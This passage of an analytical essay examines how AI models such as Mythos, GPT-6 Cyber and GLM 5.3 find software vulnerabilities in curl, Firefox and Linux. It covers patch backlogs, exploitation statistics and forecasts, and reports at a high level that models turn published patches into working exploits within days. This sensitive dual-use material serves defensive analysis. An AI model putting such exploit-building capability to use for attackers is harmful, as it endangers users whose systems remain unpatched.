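In searches of the Linux kernel, which is far larger than curl, the number of flaws found depended heavily on how people used the model. Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described his team's searches in a keynote at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, the team first found about 300 flaws with earlier GPT models. A newspaper had reported that Mythos found 479, and the team attributed the difference to the workflow around the model, meaning the steps that direct its search. With similar workflows, three GPT models found about 600. The team then trained them on the properties of known vulnerabilities, and the total reached about 1,000.

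The team found flaws faster than it could report them, so most were probably still in the kernel when the next search began. These searches therefore did not test whether flaws run out as they are fixed. The growth from 300 to 1,000 came from better searching. The first result understated the number of flaws in the kernel by a factor of more than three, and the last may also be too low.

The overlap between the team's 1,000 flaws and the 479 from Mythos would be more informative than either total, but the published figures do not include it. Under the capture–recapture formula, 400 shared flaws would imply about 1,200 in all, while 50 would imply about 9,600. Even with the overlap, the estimate could be too low, because AI models probably find many of the same easy flaws.

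The curl project provides some evidence about overlap, but no rate. Stenberg says he gets duplicate reports because more than one person runs the same tools. AISLE's six finds after the two empty lists suggest that different tools can find very different bugs. An attacker who builds a different workflow around the defender's model could therefore gain many zero-days, and the Arizona results suggest that a small university team can do that.

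### Can defenders find them all?

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded from the 271 flaws that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. He argued that attackers have had the advantage because an expert could spend months finding one flaw that automated tools missed, and that this advantage disappears if machines can find everything such experts can. Mozilla had seen no kind of vulnerability that people could find and Mythos could not, and Mythos had found none that were beyond the best human researchers. Holley thought future models were unlikely to reveal entirely new kinds, because people design software like Firefox in parts that they can reason about.

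The security researcher Timothée Chauvin estimated that Mythos and earlier methods had probably found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they examined, because nobody had searched most of that code for vulnerabilities before and severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right lines. If he is right, at most 30% of the severe flaws remain, so all later searches together can find at most 43% as many as had already been found (30 / 70). The 81 vulnerabilities that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox are 30% of the 271 that Mythos found, which is within that limit, but the 81 may not all be severe, and later searches will find more.

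The serious flaw in curl is evidence against Chauvin's estimate, since Mythos had searched curl in May without reporting the flaw, but it is weak evidence because the estimate covers many programs. The flaw was also a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. Chauvin had named such flaws as a likely exception because they are hard to spot by reading code. This case suggests that the remaining severe flaws may be of the kinds that AI finds hardest to detect.

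Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, argues that some flaws can't be found by reading the code. Suppose a hospital allows only doctors who are US citizens to see certain records, but its software also gives access to nurse practitioners who are citizens. If nobody has written the rule down, reading the program won't reveal the mistake. Other flaws arise between systems that belong to different organisations, none of which can see the others' code. A mathematical proof doesn't remove this problem, because it rests on assumptions. A program may be proven safe as long as its input data is safe, and still fail if a trusted website that supplies the data has been hacked.

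Saxe also says we can't tell when the easy flaws have run out. He compares finding bugs to fishing in a murky lake, a comparison he recalls coming from the security researcher Halvar Flake. People may stop catching fish because they have the wrong rod, while there are still fish in the lake. What happened at curl in August and September fits this well.

Holley and Saxe are partly talking about different software. Anyone can read a browser's code, and public standards describe much of what it should do, so a model has most of what it needs to recognise a mistake. A hospital's records system depends on rules that may be unwritten and known only to its staff. Holley's conclusion is more plausible for browsers and widely shared libraries than for the many programs that organisations write for themselves.

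Vulnerabilities can also become sparse before defenders have found them all. Saxe's hidden flaws are a reason to doubt this only if attackers can find them. Attackers often know even less than defenders do about an organisation's unwritten rules, but they can experiment with a running system and notice when it lets them see something they shouldn't.

### Code written by AI

AI could also add flaws by writing more of the code. AI-written code cannot explain much of curl's surge, since so many of the flaws are years older than AI coding tools, but it may affect how many flaws there are to find later.

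In his weekly letter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg reported a "steep rise" over the previous month in proposed code changes that contributors had made partly with AI. The quality was uneven, and he suspected that some contributors did not understand what their tools had produced. The maintainers can reject these proposals, and curl now allows each contributor only two open submissions at a time. curl also uses AI to review proposed changes, and Stenberg says the code the project accepts would be worse without it. His reports contain evidence that AI can make curl's code better or worse, but they do not measure its net effect on new vulnerabilities.

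The amount of new code may matter as much as its quality. In November someone published an AI-made rewrite of curl in Rust, 340,000 lines long, which reportedly took a little over three weeks and cost $8,600, or about two and a half cents a line. The number of new flaws is the number of new lines multiplied by the flaws per line, so if code becomes that cheap, the total can grow even while each line gets safer. By Stenberg's count, a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

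Researchers could measure the effect by comparing the flaws in AI-written and human-written code of the same age and purpose, after searching both equally hard. Mozilla is concerned that AI may write programs too complicated for people to understand, with flaws that grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. That would undermine Holley's argument that the search for flaws can end, which relies on people being able to reason about the code.

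## Whether fixes or attacks come first

Finding a vulnerability protects users only after someone has checked that it is real, the software's maintainers have written, tested and released a patch, and users have installed it. Publishing the patch also carries the risk that worried Rescorla, since attackers can compare the new code with the old, find the flaw and attack anyone who has not updated. Security researchers call a public flaw an N-day while some machines still lack the fix.

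For this reason, a search that uses up a sparse supply of flaws can still help attackers for a time. In the earlier example, a better tool raised discoveries from 50 a year to 500, and they fell back towards 50 as the stock shrank. Suppose a flaw takes an average of three months to go from discovery to an installed fix. Before the new tool, about 12 known flaws were waiting for an installed fix at any time. With the tool, that number climbs to about 83 in the sixth month, is still about 33 after two years, and then drifts back to 12. If the average delay were one month, the peak would be about 34. Attackers who wait for patches therefore have more flaws to exploit for several years, even though those who hunt for unknown flaws do worse throughout.

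The example assumes the delay stays the same however many flaws arrive. That is optimistic, because people still do much of the checking and repair.

### From find to installed fix

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and pays six outside security firms to check some of the results. Its public dashboard, last updated on 2 November, shows a count for each stage (Anthropic, 2026).

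| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by outside firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

On 22 May the dashboard had listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. Since then the patched share has doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those five months Anthropic sent out about 149 reports a week, and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the present backlog, even with no new reports. The true position may be somewhat better, since patches lag behind reports and Anthropic does not hear of every patch. But a flaw counts as patched once its maintainers release a fix, and many users may not have installed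 it.

In its first update on the project, Anthropic said the bottleneck was the human capacity to check, report and patch flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic has since sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. This gets reports out faster but leaves the maintainers to identify any false ones.

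Many of the findings are also less serious than they first appear. The outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The backlog therefore overstates the danger, though the maintainers still considered about half of the findings in Garrity's comparison serious.

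False reports used to be the main complaint about AI bug-finding. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that about a fifth of that year's submissions to curl were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all submissions described a real vulnerability. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to send junk. By spring the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had roughly tripled, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. The team still had as much work to do, because it could no longer dismiss most reports, and this was still true when it took July off from vulnerability reports.

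Mozilla went through a similar change. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), early trials with models such as GPT-4 produced too many false alarms to be practical. Newer systems test each suspected flaw and discard those they cannot reproduce, so engineers spend less time on false reports and more on repairs. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that Firefox's team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Between February and October, Mozilla released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. If the team's size has not changed much, each fix now takes less than half as much effort as before.

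The people who install patches also have more work. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft's fixed a record 622. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, now recommends installing the most urgent patches within three days.

Rushing out a patch is risky, because a faulty one can break the systems it is meant to protect. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The update did not repair a vulnerability, but it showed what can happen when a mistake reaches all of a company's customers at once. In November 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the large number of flaws found by AI could cause more outages if companies handle them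 badly. His warning doesn't establish how often this happens, but the risk gives companies a good reason to test patches before installing them. Their machines stay open to attack during the testing.

### Attacks built from patches

Turning a patch into an exploit, a working method of attack, used to take an expert days or weeks. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, given 18 recent Firefox patches, built working exploits for eight of the flaws without human help. The model also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish, so keeping source code secret is only a partial defence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built 948 exploits that give an ordinary user greater control of a machine, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously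 Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber can do this, and so can GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3 on six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the finished version reaches users, so for each version the researchers gave the model only information that was public on the release date. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that it produced a working exploit all six times. The exploits could have stolen files from a user who merely visited a prepared web page. Each cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12.

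The low price excludes preparation, which brought total spending on the Firefox tests to more than $100,000. Attempts to attack Google's Chrome failed after a similar sum was spent. Ament and colleagues caution that a stronger model or better instructions might change that result.

To attack the most recent Firefox versions, the model needed a second, unpublished vulnerability as well as the patches, because it had to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch AI reported that vulnerability to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the next attacker will have to find another.

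Mozilla is planning a defence based on attackers' need for more than one flaw. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that the company warned in October that it had seen signs that GLM 5.3 could exploit some flaws that stronger models had found and Mozilla had fixed. It has moved to weekly releases and now keeps the tests that accompany a fix secret until the patch is out, because such a test can reveal how the flaw works. It also intends to release fixes for different layers of the browser's protection at different times. A published patch would then give an attacker one part of an attack, and they would have to find the other independently.

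How well this works depends on whether vulnerabilities are sparse. If each layer has few unknown flaws, an attacker who learns of one from a patch may not find a second before users update. If flaws are dense, the attacker can probably find a second without waiting for a patch to reveal it.

### What attackers have done

So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI found for defenders. In July, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compared 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI with VulnCheck's records of attacks. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. Only one of the 14 came from Anthropic's project.

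With only 14 cases, chance alone could easily move the rate between about 0.7% and 2.2%. The two rates are also not fully comparable, because VulnCheck's general rate of 1.4% counts all the flaws added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities during the half-year, including those published long before, but divides that count by only the number of flaws published in that half-year. The AI-found flaws were probably newer on average, so attackers had had less time to use them, and their eventual rate could be higher than usual.

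Across all software, attacks grew more slowly than discoveries. VulnCheck added 495 exploited vulnerabilities to its list in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while new CVE entries rose by 45%. Attackers used roughly 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, about as many as in the comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. This is evidence that attacks do not rise in proportion to discoveries.

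The median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack on it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Attackers may be working faster, or they may be neglecting old flaws because there are so many more new ones. The second explanation would lower the median even if nobody worked faster.

Counts like these leave out undetected attacks. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and it saw attacks on them using 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's official list. Garrity's 1,061 AI-found flaws also exclude any that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves, which are the ones defenders should fear most. The strongest bug-hunting programmes began in April and May, and with a median delay of 80 days, many attacks using the flaws they found would have come after the study's cut-off in June.

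Google's figures, which run through August, are more worrying. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 212, two thirds more than 2025. Google's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, so the two probably use different criteria, and their growth rates are not directly comparable.

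Google attributed the rise to attackers quickly exploiting selected dangerous flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Its analyst Kelli Vanderlee suggested that attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and public announcements than to search for unknown flaws, which fits the Firefox experiments.

The same analysis, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), found that AI-found vulnerabilities were more likely than others to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, reports that half of them do. At curl, by contrast, most of the recent AI finds have been of low severity. One likely reason is that people choose where to use the tools and which results to report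 first. Anthropic, for example, gives priority to high and critical findings. Google's figure may therefore reflect those choices more than the flaws that remain in software.

Criminals have used AI on a zero-day in at least one case. In May Google reported that several criminal groups had planned to use an unknown flaw to bypass the second login step of a popular open-source system. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that the attempt failed and that the attack code showed signs of having been written by AI, including a made-up severity rating. CyberScoop reported that Google had not determined whether AI had also found the flaw.

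### Forecasts

Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) argues that AI could reverse the "defender's dilemma", in which defenders have to stop every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once. AI would do this by taking on work for which defenders have never had enough people. Google's own browser, Chrome, is a good example. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Chrome uses AI to find, sort and patch flaws, and now sends out updates every week. But Google controls every stage of that process, including the automatic update. Most of the 680 open-source projects that have received Anthropic's reports have far fewer staff and cannot update their users' machines.

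AI companies argue for giving defenders the strongest models first, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that such a head start might last four to seven months, which is how long recent open models took to match the cyber abilities of closed models. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

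Firefox can fix hundreds of flaws in half a year, but maintainers have patched only an eighth of the flaws Anthropic has reported. Defenders' advantage can also end early, because a weaker model that could not have found a flaw may still be able to exploit it once the fix is public. Defenders can reply that waiting would be worse, because open models will eventually find many of the same flaws, and a patch that some people have installed by then is better than no patch.

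In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued for settling such disputes with data and simple mathematics, using the race between patches and exploits as one example. For illustration, if half of the remaining unpatched machines install a fix each week, an exploit that arrives after 30 days can reach about 5% of the machines that were initially unpatched, while one that arrives after two days can reach 82%. To keep the share at 5% against the faster exploit, users would have to halve the number of unpatched machines roughly every eleven hours. Automatic updates might approach that speed for a browser, but hospitals and factories often cannot restart their machines whenever a patch appears.

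In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that this difference in speed would separate systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats from a large number that become more vulnerable. Murphy and Stone's argument about companies that run old software and patch slowly leads to the same conclusion. VulnCheck's records offer some support, since a third of the newly exploited vulnerabilities were in systems for managing websites, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. Small organisations run many such sites and may have nobody whose job is to update them. They can avoid part of the problem by renting software from a provider that installs patches for them, but they then depend on how quickly the provider does so.

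In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron expected attackers to benefit first and defenders later. Attackers can adopt a new tool at once, while defenders have to change how they build and maintain software. They suggested that companies could eventually search their own code continuously and repair flaws before attackers find them. Garrity disagrees about the first stage. He thinks access to advanced models is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first, and he calls the effect on attacks so far "real but modest".

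The two sides may have different attackers in mind. Garrity's argument concerns flaws that attackers find before the software's maker does, and Google's figures support the view that new zero-days are not driving the rise in attacks. Schneier and his co-authors have a stronger case where attackers can use flaws that defenders have already found and published. The later stage they describe, in which defenders gain, requires fixes to reach users about as quickly as AI can turn a patch into an attack. Firefox and Chrome come closer to this than most software because they release weekly, but GLM 5.3 needed less than two days to turn a patch into an attack.
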